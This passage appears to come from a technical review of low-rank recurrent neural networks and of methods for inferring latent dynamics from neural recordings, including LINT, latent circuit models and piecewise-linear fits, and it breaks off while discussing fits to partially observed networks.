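Miller and Fumarola showed in 2012 that the two forms are equivalent. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) covers input that changes over time. If h(t) is the total input inside the nonlinearity of the rate form, the equivalent current form has the input h + τ dh/dt. Conversely, the rate form receives a smoothed copy of the current form's input, so a sudden step of size 1 in the current form's input becomes a gradual rise, 1 − e^(−t/τ), in the rate form's input. *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025) uses this conversion to compare a spiking network with a simpler rate model, giving the rate model a smoothed version of the spiking network's average input.

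A low-rank W has no inverse, and the substitution always gives a pre-activation with no remainder, because Wr lies along the columns of M. The rate form can still reproduce a state with a remainder if it receives an extra input that starts at x⊥ and decays with time constant τ. This input replaces the remainder that the current form includes in the network's state.

The two forms therefore differ mainly in which variable is called the activity. With constant input and no remainder, both have the same latent variables. The unit outputs differ slightly, since N f(x) equals κ + τ dκ/dt and so leads κ whenever κ is changing. The choice of form also affects the apparent tuning of single units, because x is linear in κ and r usually is not.

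### From sums over units to averages over weights

The latent equation still contains a sum over all D units. To simplify it, write unit i's embedding weight as m_i and its encoding weight as n_i/D. With one latent variable and no input,

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/D) Σ n_i f(m_i κ)

The last term is now an average. If the pairs (m_i, n_i) are drawn independently from some distribution, the average approaches its expected value as the network grows, with a random error proportional to 1/√D. In a very large network, the latent dynamics depend on the distribution of the weights and no longer on the particular values drawn.

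*High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) solves this limit exactly for a network in the current form. Each unit has a random angle on a ring, and the connection from unit j to unit i is proportional to cos(θ_i − θ_j − Δ). A trigonometric identity splits this cosine into a sum of two products, so the weights have rank two. Each unit outputs 1 if its pre-activation is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

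At any moment, the active units are those whose angles lie within 90 degrees of the direction of κ. With Δ = 45 degrees and a suitable connection strength, their combined recurrent drive has length √2 and points 45 degrees ahead of κ. It therefore has a component of 1 along κ and a component of 1 at right angles to it. If ρ is the distance of κ from the origin, then

τ dρ/dt = 1 − ρ

while κ turns at an angular speed of 1/(ρτ). From any starting point except the origin, the network ends up circling at distance 1, completing a turn every 6.3τ.

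#### What Gaussian weights allow

Another tractable case has embedding and encoding weights drawn from a joint Gaussian distribution with zero mean. Integration by parts then gives

average of n f(mκ) = (average of nm) × κ × (average slope of f)

In a large network, the average of nm is the number NM. If g is the average slope of f across the units, the latent equation becomes

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (NM) g κ

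For tanh, g is 1 when κ = 0 and falls toward zero as κ grows and the units saturate. A fixed point away from zero requires g = 1/NM, so it exists only if NM is greater than 1. For example, if the embedding weights have variance 1 and NM = 2, the latent variable settles near +1.3 or −1.3. The network still stores one bit when the weights vary widely across units.

Adding latent variables does not add memories in this case. For K latent variables, NM is a K by K matrix, but g is still a single number. If the embedding weights are uncorrelated and scaled to variance 1, g depends only on the distance of κ from the origin. If the eigenvalues of NM are also real and distinct, each eigenvalue λ greater than 1 gives a pair of fixed points along its eigenvector, at the distance where g = 1/λ. Beiran and colleagues showed that a small displacement from such a point along another eigenvector, with eigenvalue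 λ′, grows at the rate (λ′/λ − 1)/τ, so only the pair with the largest eigenvalue is stable.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 2 and 1.5. At the fixed points for 1.5, a displacement toward the other eigenvector grows at a rate of 0.33/τ, so these points are saddles. At the fixed points for 2, such a displacement shrinks at a rate of 0.25/τ, so they are stable. In general, only the pair with the largest eigenvalue is stable, so the network has at most two memories, whatever its rank.

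If the leading pair of eigenvalues is complex with a real part above 1, the network oscillates at an angular frequency equal to the ratio of the imaginary part to the real part, divided by τ. If the two leading eigenvalues are equal, the large-network equation has a ring of stable states. In simulations with 1,000 units, Beiran and colleagues found that chance differences among the weights broke the ring. Usually two stable points remained on it, and the state drifted slowly toward one of them.

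### Several populations

One Gaussian population allows at most two memories because all directions share the same average slope g. Beiran and colleagues therefore divided the units into populations, each with its own Gaussian distribution of weights. Different populations can then saturate at different values of κ, so the feedback is stronger in some regions of κ than in others.

With two populations, even a rank-one network can have three stable states. Suppose the populations are equal in size, the average of nm is −3 in the first and +4 in the second, and the first has much larger embedding weights, so it saturates sooner. Near κ = 0, no units are saturated and the overall feedback is ½(−3 + 4) = 0.5. This is less than 1, so the leak outweighs it and zero is stable. At larger κ, when the first population's average slope is almost zero and the second's is still 0.8, the feedback is ½ ×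 4 × 0.8 = 1.6, and κ moves further from zero. It stops where the second population's slope has fallen to 0.5, which brings the feedback down to 1. The stable states are zero, one positive value and one negative value.

Beiran and colleagues note that more populations can give more stable states, and that classical Hopfield networks, which store chosen activity patterns as attractors, are a limiting case. They credit Dubreuil and colleagues with using several populations to combine stable oscillations and stable fixed points in one network.

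With enough populations, a rank-K network can approximate any K-dimensional dynamical system, because each population can act like one hidden unit in the feedforward network of the approximation theorem. This happens when the population's spread shrinks until all its units have the same weights.

### Four memories in two dimensions

The two-bit flip-flop task needs four stable states, more than any single zero-mean Gaussian population can provide. Two populations are enough. Let half the units have embedding weights (2, 0) and encoding weights (2/D, 0), and let the other half have embedding weights (0, 2) and encoding weights (0, 2/D). Each latent variable is then the average activity of one population. If each population receives its own input, the latent equations are

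τ dκ₁/dt = −κ₁ + tanh(2κ₁ + u₁)

τ dκ₂/dt = −κ₂ + tanh(2κ₂ + u₂)

These are two copies of the one-bit memory. Without input, each variable has three fixed points, so the plane has nine: four stable points near (±0.957, ±0.957), four saddles between neighbouring stable points, and an unstable point at the origin.

For this network, NM is twice the identity matrix. A network with a single Gaussian population and the same NM has a ring of stable states in the large-network limit. The two networks' weight matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so these eigenvalues alone do not determine what a network can remember.

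A constant input to the first channel can update one bit without disturbing the other. When u₁ exceeds about 0.53, κ₁ loses its negative stable state, as the single unit did, and only three fixed points remain in the plane, two of them stable. Both stable points have positive κ₁ but differ in the sign of κ₂. All nine fixed points return when the input ends.

The trained rank-two network of Dinc and colleagues loses two of its four memories in the same way, and its units are grouped similarly. After the latent variables are aligned with the outputs, only a few units are substantially tuned, each to a single bit. The constructed network shows how such an arrangement can work, although the two latent variables in a trained network need not be completely separate.

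### How many units a slow variable needs

The large-network equations are only as accurate as the averages they rely on, so slow latent variables need many units. With one latent variable and Gaussian weights, κ grows at the rate (NM − 1)/τ near zero, so a variable 100 times slower than the units needs NM = 1.01. In a network of 1,000 units with randomly drawn weights and a correlation of 0.7 between encoding and embedding weights, NM has a standard error of about 0.056. NM would therefore fall below 1 in roughly four networks out of ten, and those networks would have no memory. The error formula given earlier divides this standard error by the intended excess of 0.01.

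Dinc and colleagues needed about a million 1-millisecond units for dynamics lasting seconds, but found that about 1,000 were enough when the latent variable was roughly as fast as the units. At a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives an error of 11% for the fast case with 1,000 units. For a time constant of one second, it gives 175% even with a million units, which suggests that a million is close to the minimum for dynamics this slow.

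Dinc and colleagues drew the weights at random because training large networks was impractical. At 5,000 units, training converged only with much lower learning rates. They had trained networks of 100 units, and the encoding and embedding weights in those networks were scattered around zero and positively correlated. They used this pattern to construct the larger networks.

Smaller networks can work if their weights are adjusted after being drawn. With one latent variable, multiplying every encoding weight by the same factor can set NM to exactly 1.01, which corrects the growth rate near zero. A brain would need a process to keep this factor accurate as its connections changed.

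Recording from only some of the units causes a similar sampling problem. In a simple model of a two-state memory, Dinc and colleagues estimated that the error in the reconstructed growth rate is proportional to the latent variable's time constant divided by the square root of the number of recorded units, as long as the recorded units are a small part of the population. For the same error, a latent variable that is twice as slow would require recording about four times as many neurons.

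### Noise in the latent variables

Noise affects the two forms differently. In the rate form, if each unit's rate of change includes independent noise ξ_i, multiplying the equation by N adds the term Nξ to the latent equation, which still does not contain the activity. The future of κ is random, but its probabilities depend only on the current κ and the input. In the one-bit network, κ is an average over all units, so its noise is smaller than a single unit's by a factor of √D.

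In the current form, independent noise pushes x in every direction and keeps creating a new remainder, so waiting for the remainder to decay no longer helps. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely avoid this by making the noise, like the recurrent drive, act only along the columns of M. A state that starts with no remainder then never acquires one.

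This restriction also simplifies training. The usual method runs the network forward in time and adjusts the weights to reduce errors along the whole trajectory, which is slow and often unstable for noisy data. If the target is dκ/dt = G(κ) plus noise, with time measured in units of τ, the weights only need to satisfy

N f(Mκ + b) + c ≈ κ + G(κ)

where c is a constant input to the latent variables. The left side is again a feedforward network with one hidden layer, which can be trained on individual points in the latent space. A second term in the training objective matches the size of the noise. Once trained, the weights are put back into the recurrent network, which then runs by itself.

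Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used this method to reproduce a noisy van der Pol oscillator with a 64-unit network, and the chaotic Lorenz and Dadras systems with networks of 512 and 1,024 units. Training all the weights worked much better than fitting only the output weights by regression.

They also trained a network of 256 units to behave like a ball on a noisy landscape with four wells, each representing a memory. A constant input tilts the landscape, changing its height from V(κ) to V(κ) − c·κ, where c is the force the input exerts on κ. Unlike the input in the flip-flop example, a tilt can make one well deeper than the rest without removing the other memories, and noise can then carry the state to that well. After a long time, the probability density at any point is proportional to exp(−2V/σ²), where σ is the strength of the noise. If one well is deeper than another by σ², the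 density at its bottom is about 7.4 times higher.

Other networks, with 128 units each, moved through three, four or five memories in a fixed order without any change in input. Their target dynamics combined the pull toward the wells with a circulating push designed to leave the long-run probability of each state unchanged. Cycling requires asymmetric connections because, apart from noise, a network with symmetric weights can only move downhill on an energy landscape.

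The method only handles noise of constant strength, because noise added in this way cannot depend on the network's state. The noise must also be correlated across units in a specific way. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues suggest that fluctuations in a shared input could have this structure more naturally than noise arising within individual neurons, but they chose the structure to simplify the analysis and did not base it on measurements.

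With unrestricted noise, a linear network can still have an exact low-dimensional description, though it may need more latent variables. Valente and colleagues compared low-rank linear networks with latent linear dynamical systems, a standard statistical model in which a few hidden variables drive the recorded activity and measurement noise is added afterwards. In a network, noise in the units also feeds back through the encoding weights and affects later activity. The statistical model may therefore need latent variables for the directions in N as well as those in M, up to 2K in total.

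The reverse conversion is usually only approximate. In the statistical model, past recordings help separate the hidden variables from measurement noise, but a linear network's next state depends only on its present activity and new noise. Valente and colleagues tested this with one hidden variable and heavy measurement noise. A 3-unit network matched to the model's correlations over a single time step failed to reproduce the model's correlations over longer intervals. With 100 units, the difference almost disappeared, because averaging across units allowed the hidden variable to be read from activity at a single moment.

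## Methods for fitting latent dynamics to a network's activity

An analyst can read both maps of a low-rank network directly from its weights. But neuroscientists can rarely measure the weights of a brain circuit, and most trained artificial networks have full-rank weights. In these cases the analyst starts from the activity, assumes a form for the latent dynamics and the maps, and adjusts their parameters until the model reproduces that activity.

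According to *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026), most such models have three parts: a rule for how the latent variables change, a function from the latent variables to the activity, and an observation model. The observation model describes how the recordings arise from the activity, for example as random spikes around a firing rate. The second part is usually a static decoder, r = G(κ), which together with the latent rule determines each unit's drive through the formula given earlier. The encoding map is separate from these three parts; some methods give a formula for it, while others estimate the latent variables statistically.

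### Linear dynamical systems

The simplest model is the latent linear dynamical system from the previous section. In discrete time,

κ(t+1) = Aκ(t) + noise

y(t) = Cκ(t) + noise

where y(t) is the recorded activity at step t. The recordings go in, and the fit chooses the matrices A and C and the noise levels that make the recordings most probable. The usual algorithm alternates between estimating the latent variables with the current parameters and improving the parameters with the current estimates. It produces a linear rule, a linear embedding C and an estimated path for the latent variables.

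The encoding map is a Kalman filter, which predicts the latent variables from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction with the new recording:

estimate = prediction + G(y − C × prediction)

The gain G is larger when the recordings are less noisy. If GC is the identity matrix, the prediction cancels out and the estimate depends only on the current recording. Otherwise the estimate also depends on earlier recordings, a dependence that linear low-rank networks lack.

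In the previous section's example from Valente and colleagues, the filter's equations give the current recording about 30% of the weight with 3 units and 85% with 100, if the squared embedding weights average 1. This is why the larger network matches better. The models also agree at any size if the measurement noise never moves the activity along the columns of C.

### Low-rank networks fitted to activity

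A linear rule cannot have two isolated stable states, so tasks like the flip-flop need a nonlinear one. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) fits nonlinear low-rank networks to activity with a method called LINT. LINT requires the task's inputs and the activity of every recorded unit over time, on single trials or averaged over trials of the same condition. The model has one unit for each recorded unit and follows the current form with f = tanh. Gradient descent adjusts M, N and the input weights B to minimise the squared difference between the model's activity and the recorded activity, summed over units, times and conditions. The analyst raises the rank until the fit stops improving.

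The result is a complete network whose weights give both maps as in the previous section, with x = Mκ + Bv, where v is the smoothed input, and r = tanh(x). The latent variables κ are smoothed copies of the weighted sums Nr.

Valente and colleagues first tested the method on low-rank networks of 512 units, trained on four tasks. The fits had an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.91 and 0.98. The individual weights matched much less closely, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.57 between original and fitted values.

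Different encoding weights can produce the same activity. Suppose two units have the same embedding weight and the same input, so their activity is always equal. Encoding weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) then give the same weighted sum, so they cannot be distinguished from recordings of the activity. Their difference, (1, −1), is at right angles to the embedding weights, M = (1, 1).

Valente and colleagues therefore removed the part of N at right angles to M and B and compared the remaining weights, which they call the effective weights. The correlations rose to 0.99 for two decision tasks and 0.93 for a working-memory task, but only to 0.63 for a task that requires judging whether two successive stimuli match. The removed part has no influence if the units are linear or if a large network has Gaussian weights. In other networks, tanh can create patterns of activity outside the span of M and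 B, so some of the removed part may matter.

#### Full-rank networks

The researchers then fitted low-rank networks to the activity of full-rank ones. Rank one was enough for context-dependent decisions and rank two for matching stimuli. When they instead truncated the singular value decomposition of the original decision network's weight matrix W, they needed a rank of 4 or 5 to do as well, and a much higher rank under some training settings. Truncation keeps the components of W with the largest singular values, even if the activity never contains their input patterns, whereas the fit depends only on activity that occurs.

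In the rank-one decision network, two groups of units received strong input from the context cues. Each cue moved one group onto the flat part of tanh, where further input hardly changes a unit's output. Silencing either group impaired performance in one context but not the other. Valente and colleagues silenced the same units in the original full-rank network and saw the same effects, although the two groups were not apparent in its weights.

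The method also tolerates missing units. Rank-one fits to the decision network stayed accurate even when they included only 1% of its units, whereas fits with unrestricted rank became less accurate after fewer units were left out.

#### Monkey recordings

Valente and colleagues also fitted networks to the prefrontal recordings of Mante and colleagues, which covered 727 neurons from one monkey and 574 from the other. They smoothed the activity, averaged it over trials and reduced it to 12 principal components. A rank-one network then explained 66% of the variance in held-out conditions for the first monkey and 57% for the second, and higher ranks added little. With a linear readout, the fitted networks could also perform the task. Because the preprocessing had already removed much of the variability, the model explains a smaller share of the variance in the raw recordings.

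Most neurons had small weights in the fitted networks. Silencing 570 of the 727 model units for the first monkey, or 389 of the 574 for the second, did not significantly change performance. This is only a prediction about the monkeys, because the silencing was done in the models.

### Variants of the low-rank fit

#### Noise in the latent variables

LINT's networks are deterministic, so the same starting state and input always give the same activity, but real activity varies from trial to trial. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the latent variables and fits its size along with the weights. As in the noisy networks of the previous section, the noise acts only along the columns of M, so the latent dynamics remain closed apart from the noise.

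The fit uses a set of guesses, called particles, about the latent variables. At each time step, every particle moves according to the model and is pulled toward the activity recorded at that step. Each particle is then weighted by how well it fits that activity, and particles with large weights replace those with small ones. The average weights are used to estimate the probability of the whole recording under the model, and gradient ascent on the logarithm of this estimate adjusts the parameters. The particles serve as the encoding map, and the embedding is again linear for the pre-activation.

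On one minute of recordings from 64 scalp electrodes, this model needed 3 latent variables to match the accuracy of an earlier deterministic model with 16. Pals and colleagues suggest that the data reflect simple dynamics with noise rather than complicated deterministic chaos. The number of latent variables needed therefore depends partly on how much variation the analyst lets the model treat as noise.

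They also fitted a rank-three network to spikes from the hippocampus of running rats. Run on its own, the network oscillated at the same frequency as the theta rhythm in the rats' local field potential, which was not used in the fit. In a second set of recordings, the latent variables of a rank-four network predicted the rats' position on a track with an R² of 0.79.

#### Independent groups

None of these fits determines a basis for the latent variables. FacRNN, the grouped method from *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, sets one by penalising dependence between groups of variables, though variables in the same group may depend on one another. Its encoder takes weighted sums of the activity at the previous time step, and its decoder maps these sums linearly to the current pre-activations. Together they form a low-rank network with W = MN.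 Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data, minus the penalty.

In a simulation with two independent three-dimensional systems and 20 units, FacRNN and the standard low-rank fit reconstructed the activity about equally well (R² near 0.85) and recovered the overall weights equally well. But the measured dependence between the groups of latent variables was 0.13 for FacRNN and 0.86 for the standard fit, compared with 0.1 for the true latent variables. The penalty therefore selected among descriptions that fit the activity about equally well.

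The test on real neurons used 154 cells from the motor cortex of a monkey reaching in eight directions. With two groups of two latent variables, one group followed horizontal hand position and the other vertical, with an R² of about 0.8. With two single variables, R² was only about 0.65. The match was worse for axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the separation did not come merely from choosing convenient axes afterwards. The analyst must still choose the number and size of the groups in advance, and the assumption of independence may be false for the brain.

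#### Weights that change with context

Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, fitted many conditions together by letting the weights vary with context. Each trial has a context vector, a short list of numbers that are all initially zero. A feedforward network, the hypernetwork, turns this vector into the matrices M and N of a low-rank recurrent network. Training jointly adjusts the context vectors and the hypernetwork to minimise the squared error in the activity. Within each context, the two maps have the same form as in LINT.

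Jamkhandi and colleagues tested JEDI on a network that had learned to remember a direction and respond to it later. Across 2,880 trials, each covering one phase of the task, the fit had an R² of 0.94, and its fixed points formed approximately the same ring as the original network's. In a separate simulated test, a version without the low-rank constraint generalised much worse. In recordings from monkey motor cortex, the eigenvalues of the fitted weights moved closer to the edge of stability when the monkey went from preparing a reach to making it.

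This last result is hard to interpret because the fitted networks receive no external input, so any effect of changing input must appear as a change in the recurrent weights. In one simulation, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a network with sine waves of different frequencies while its recurrent weights stayed the same. JEDI fitted different recurrent weights to each frequency. The eigenvalues correctly reflected the rhythm of the activity, but that rhythm came from the input. The change in motor cortex could likewise come from input that arrives when the movement begins.

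### Dynamics built from linear pieces

Another way to get nonlinear dynamics is to join several linear systems. In a switching linear dynamical system, a discrete label k says which system is active:

dκ/dt = A_k κ + b_k

The activity is r = Mκ + d, where d is a constant offset for each unit. Approximate Bayesian inference estimates the linear systems, the embedding, the latent path and the switch times from the recordings. In the original switching linear dynamical system, the switch probabilities do not depend on the latent variables. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) lets the switches depend on the continuous latent state, so the fit also shows where in latent space each linear system applies.

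For example, three linear pieces can approximate the one-bit memory from earlier sections, τ dκ/dt = −κ + tanh(2κ). Near zero, κ grows at the rate κ/τ. Near the positive memory, κ approaches 0.957 at the rate 0.83(0.957 − κ)/τ, and the piece for the negative memory mirrors this. The pieces meet at κ = ±0.43. This model has the right fixed points and stability, but where the pieces meet, κ changes at a speed of 0.43 per τ instead of the true 0.27.

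The embedding map in the stricter sense, the drive to each unit, follows from the formula for combining a decoder with a latent rule:

E(κ) = Mκ + d + τM(A_k κ + b_k)

The decoder is linear, but the drive is piecewise linear because k changes between regions. If the columns of M are linearly independent, weighted sums of r − d recover κ. The latent dynamics are then closed even for activity off the decoder's surface, as long as κ determines which piece is active. If a switch also depends on chance or on the previous label, the label must be part of the latent state. The velocity can also jump at the boundaries, because the fitted systems need not match there.

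#### Piecewise-linear networks

Piecewise-linear networks avoid these jumps. They use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative input and pass positive input unchanged. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, start from the rule

κ(t+1) = Aκ(t) + V max(0, κ(t)) + h

where A is diagonal, V holds the connections between latent variables and h is a constant. Each latent variable is either positive or not, so K variables divide the latent space into 2^K regions, each with its own linear system. The recorded time series go in, and training adjusts A, V and h to predict them. Every few steps, training replaces some of the latent variables with the recorded values, which keeps errors from building up. These variables stand for the recorded quantities themselves, so both maps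 are trivial for them, and the remaining variables are hidden.

Such networks often need at least as many latent variables as there are recorded quantities. If each of 20 variables has a ReLU, the latent space divides into about a million linear regions. Brenner and colleagues therefore gave a ReLU to only a few variables and left the rest linear. Two ReLUs produce four regions, however many latent variables the network has. On the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos, their networks recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions. Using fewer ReLUs makes the rule easier to read but does not reduce the number of latent variables.

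Low rank and piecewise linearity can be combined. In a low-rank network of ReLUs with two latent variables, each unit switches on along one line in the latent plane. One hundred units therefore divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100, or about 10^30, for 100 unrestricted ReLUs. With so few regions, Pals and colleagues could find every fixed point of such a network by solving a small linear system for each region and checking whether the solution lies inside it. Minimising the speed from many starting states, as Sussillo and Barak did, does not guarantee finding every fixed point.

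### Sequential autoencoders

Sequential autoencoders put fewer restrictions on the latent rule. The best known is LFADS, which Pandarinath and colleagues published in 2018. An encoder network reads the recorded spikes of a whole trial and produces a starting state for a second recurrent network, the generator. The encoder can also produce an input to the generator that changes over time. As the generator runs, weighted sums of its activity give a small number of "factors". Each neuron's firing rate is an exponential function of a weighted sum of these factors. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the spikes, with a penalty that limits how much information the starting state and inferred input can carry.

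The encoding depends on the whole trial, including later spikes, so it is not a function of the current activity. The generator's next state depends only on its current full state and input, but the factors generally do not follow such a rule, because two generator states can share the same factors and still develop differently. The same is true of average activity in an ordinary network. The generator's units also do not correspond to recorded neurons, so its weights do not directly predict the effect of silencing a particular cell. LINT uses a somewhat less flexible model so that each unit can stand for one neuron.

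### The latent circuit model

The methods so far leave an analyst to work out afterwards what each latent variable means for the task. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, build the meaning in. Their latent variables are the nodes of a small recurrent circuit that must perform the task as well as reproduce the activity. With time in units of τ, the model is

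r = Qκ

dκ/dt = −κ + f(wκ + w_in u)

z = w_out κ

The embedding matrix Q has D rows and K columns, w holds the connections between the nodes, u is the task input, z is the output and f is a ReLU. The columns of Q are orthonormal, so QᵀQ = I and the encoding map is κ = Qᵀr.

The fit uses the network's activity, the task inputs and the outputs. Gradient descent adjusts Q, w, w_in and w_out to minimise the sum of two errors, |r − Qκ| for the activity and |z − w_out κ| for the output, over all trials and times. At the start of the fit, each input connects to one particular node and each output comes from one particular node, so the nodes can be given names such as "motion context" or "right choice".

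Differentiating r = Qκ gives dr/dt = −r + Q f(wκ + w_in u), so the embedding map is Q f(wκ + w_in u). In a low-rank network, each unit mixes the latent variables and then applies its own nonlinearity, whereas in the latent circuit the nonlinearity acts on the nodes first and Q mixes the results. The latent circuit therefore assumes that each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the nodes' activity. A later section examines this assumption about tuning.

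#### From latent connections to the large weight matrix

Suppose the large network follows the rate form, dr/dt = −r + f(Wr + W_in u), also with ReLUs. If its activity stays at r = Qκ, multiplying both equations by Qᵀ and comparing them gives

Qᵀ f(WQκ + W_in u) = f(wκ + w_in u)

Where every ReLU is active, f can be dropped from both sides. If the equality holds throughout some region of κ and u, the coefficients must match:

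QᵀWQ = w and QᵀW_in = w_in

The small circuit's connections form a structure inside the large weight matrix, which can have full rank. In practice, this relation is approximate because the fit is imperfect and a task covers only a limited set of states and inputs.

The relation also shows how to change one latent connection. If q_i is column i of Q, adding a multiple of the rank-one matrix q_i q_jᵀ to W changes the connection from node j to node i by that multiple and leaves the other latent connections unchanged. Suppose node 1 is spread equally over units 1 and 2, and node 2 over units 3 and 4, so every nonzero entry of Q is 1/√2. Strengthening the connection from node 2 to node 1 by 0.4 then requires adding 0.2 to each of the four connections from units 3 and 4 to units 1 and 2.

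### Suppression in trained decision networks

Langdon and Engel trained networks of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units on the context-dependent decision task. They fitted a circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. In the network they examined most closely, the circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on test data.

Its connections were easy to interpret. Each sensory node excited the choice node it supported, so the red and rightward-motion nodes both excited the right-choice node. Each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature, so the colour nodes had little influence on the choice in the motion context.

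The fit used only the activity and the task's inputs and outputs, so the large network's weights provided an independent check. The entries of QᵀWQ had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted connections. Langdon and Engel then changed the large network's weights along two of the rank-one patterns. As predicted, weakening the inhibition from the motion context node to the colour nodes let colour affect choices in the motion context, and weakening the excitation from the red node to the right choice node reduced right choices in the colour context.

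To see how general the mechanism was, they trained 200 networks from different random starting weights, fitted 100 circuits to each and kept the 10 best fits. For a single network, the connections of these circuits were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98. Across networks, the connections varied about four times as much and fell into three clusters. Circuits in two of the clusters treated left and right unequally, but circuits in all three used suppression.

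The task alone did not determine the circuit. When Langdon and Engel shuffled the activity between conditions and fitted circuits that still had to perform the task, the connections varied more. Circuits from one cluster also fitted networks from another cluster worse, even with a newly fitted Q.

These networks also had the selection vector that Mante and colleagues described. Langdon and Engel regard it as a local, linear description of the same inhibition. Fixed-point analysis gives the direction that determines which input the network uses, and the latent circuit gives the connections that produce it.

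#### A variable that can be decoded but has little effect

Earlier analyses had found little suppression of the irrelevant feature. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read motion from one of their own networks. The motion signal was equally strong in both contexts along the decoder's axis, but it was suppressed in the colour context along the latent circuit's motion axis.

They then stimulated the network along each axis with the same strength. Pushing activity along the latent circuit's axis shifted choices in the motion context, while pushing it along the decoder's axis had little effect. The decoder's axis carries information about motion but contributes little to the decision.

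### The same model in monkey prefrontal cortex

Langdon and Engel fitted the latent circuit to the same prefrontal recordings that Valente and colleagues used. It explained 88% of the variance in one monkey and 76% in the other, but only within the subspace defined by Q. That subspace contained 11.0% and 7.0% of the total variance, so the circuit describes a small part of the neurons' activity. Other estimates of the task-related share of prefrontal activity are similar.

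Within this subspace, the motion and colour signals were each significantly weaker when irrelevant, and the fitted context nodes inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes. When Langdon and Engel fixed the connections between nodes at zero, the fit produced a different subspace, in which the irrelevant feature was much less suppressed, as in the earlier analyses. The same recordings therefore contained both kinds of representation, although the second subspace accounted for only about 1% of the variance.

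They could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons along either axis, so they examined error trials. If suppression keeps the irrelevant feature from affecting the choice, it should be weaker when the monkey makes a mistake. They used trials in which colour and motion pointed to opposite choices, because errors on these trials are likely to come from a failure to apply the context. Suppression was weaker on error trials in both contexts and both monkeys. This supports the mechanism, but the evidence is correlational, since a lapse that caused the error might also have weakened the suppression.

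### The methods compared

In the table, "embedding" means the map from the latent variables to the activity, and "closed" allows for external input and random noise.

| Method | Encoding | Embedding | Closed latent dynamics | Link to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear dynamical system | Kalman filter over past recordings | Linear | Yes | None |
| Low-rank network (LINT) | Smoothed weighted sums of activity | Linear for x, nonlinear for r | Yes | W = MN, one model unit per recorded unit |
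| Low-rank network with latent noise | Particles | Linear for x, nonlinear for r | Yes | W = MN |
| FacRNN | Weighted sums of the previous step's activity | Linear for x, nonlinear for r | Yes | W = MN, divided by group |
| JEDI | As in LINT | Linear for x, nonlinear for r | Yes, within one context | A separate W = MN for each context |
| Switching linear system | Statistical estimate | Linear | Yes, if κ determines the switches | None |
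| Piecewise-linear network | Recorded values set part of κ | Linear | Yes | None |
| Sequential autoencoder (LFADS) | Network that reads the whole trial | Nonlinear | For the generator, but generally not for the factors | None |
| Latent circuit | κ = Qᵀr | Linear | Yes | QᵀWQ ≈ w |

### What a good fit establishes

A good fit to held-out data shows that a small closed system can generate activity like the recorded activity under the tested conditions. If the fitted system also performs the task, as the latent circuit does, its dynamics are sufficient for the behaviour. Neither result shows that the network's own connections work the same way. Langdon and Engel make this point about their own model, so they went on to change the weights. The next section describes fits that recovered the wrong dynamics.

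The two monkey analyses show how much a model's form can affect the conclusions drawn from it. In LINT, the sensory input enters the pre-activation as Bv, where v depends only on the input. The irrelevant feature is therefore equally strong along these input axes in both contexts, and selection has to happen in the nonlinearity. The latent circuit, by contrast, can suppress the feature before it reaches the choice nodes. Both models were fitted to recordings from the same neurons, but we cannot use their R² values to decide which is right, because the two analyses processed the data differently and measured the fit against different targets.

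An intervention can distinguish between models that fit equally well. In the earlier example, two units have equal activity and encoding weights of either (1, 1) or (2, 0). Silencing the second unit halves the recurrent drive if the weights are (1, 1) and has no effect if they are (2, 0). Silencing both units removes the drive in either case. Predictions about whole groups of similar units can therefore be correct even when the weights of individual units are wrong. This may help explain why LINT's silencing predictions succeeded in the full-rank network although it only roughly recovered the individual weights.

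An experimenter can alter any pattern of connections in an artificial network, but in a brain it is more practical to stimulate chosen neurons than to change thousands of synapses in a prescribed pattern. The latent circuit predicts that stimulating prefrontal neurons along its motion axis would shift a monkey's choices in the motion context, while equally strong stimulation along the axis of a motion decoder would have much less effect.

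## When the fitted latent dynamics are wrong

A model can reproduce a network's activity almost perfectly and still have attractors that the network lacks. Researchers look for such errors by fitting models to simulated networks whose dynamics they know. In some of these tests, models that fitted well held a signal in memory indefinitely when it faded in the simulated network, or oscillated forever when the simulated network came to rest.

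### Unrecorded units

Experiments usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects a fitted model by fitting a "student" model to recordings of some of the units in a simulated "teacher" network. The conditions favoured the student, because its units leaked at the same rate as the teacher's and the input was either known or pure noise.

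The first example compares two linear networks of 500 units that add up an input over time. One is a line attractor, in which a single direction of activity excites itself strongly enough to cancel almost all of its leak, giving it a time constant of 1,000τ. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes its signal to the next and none excites itself. Extra connections from every pattern to the final one keep the activity low-dimensional. All the eigenvalues of the chain's weight matrix are zero, so it has no slow direction and retains an input only while the signal travels along the chain.

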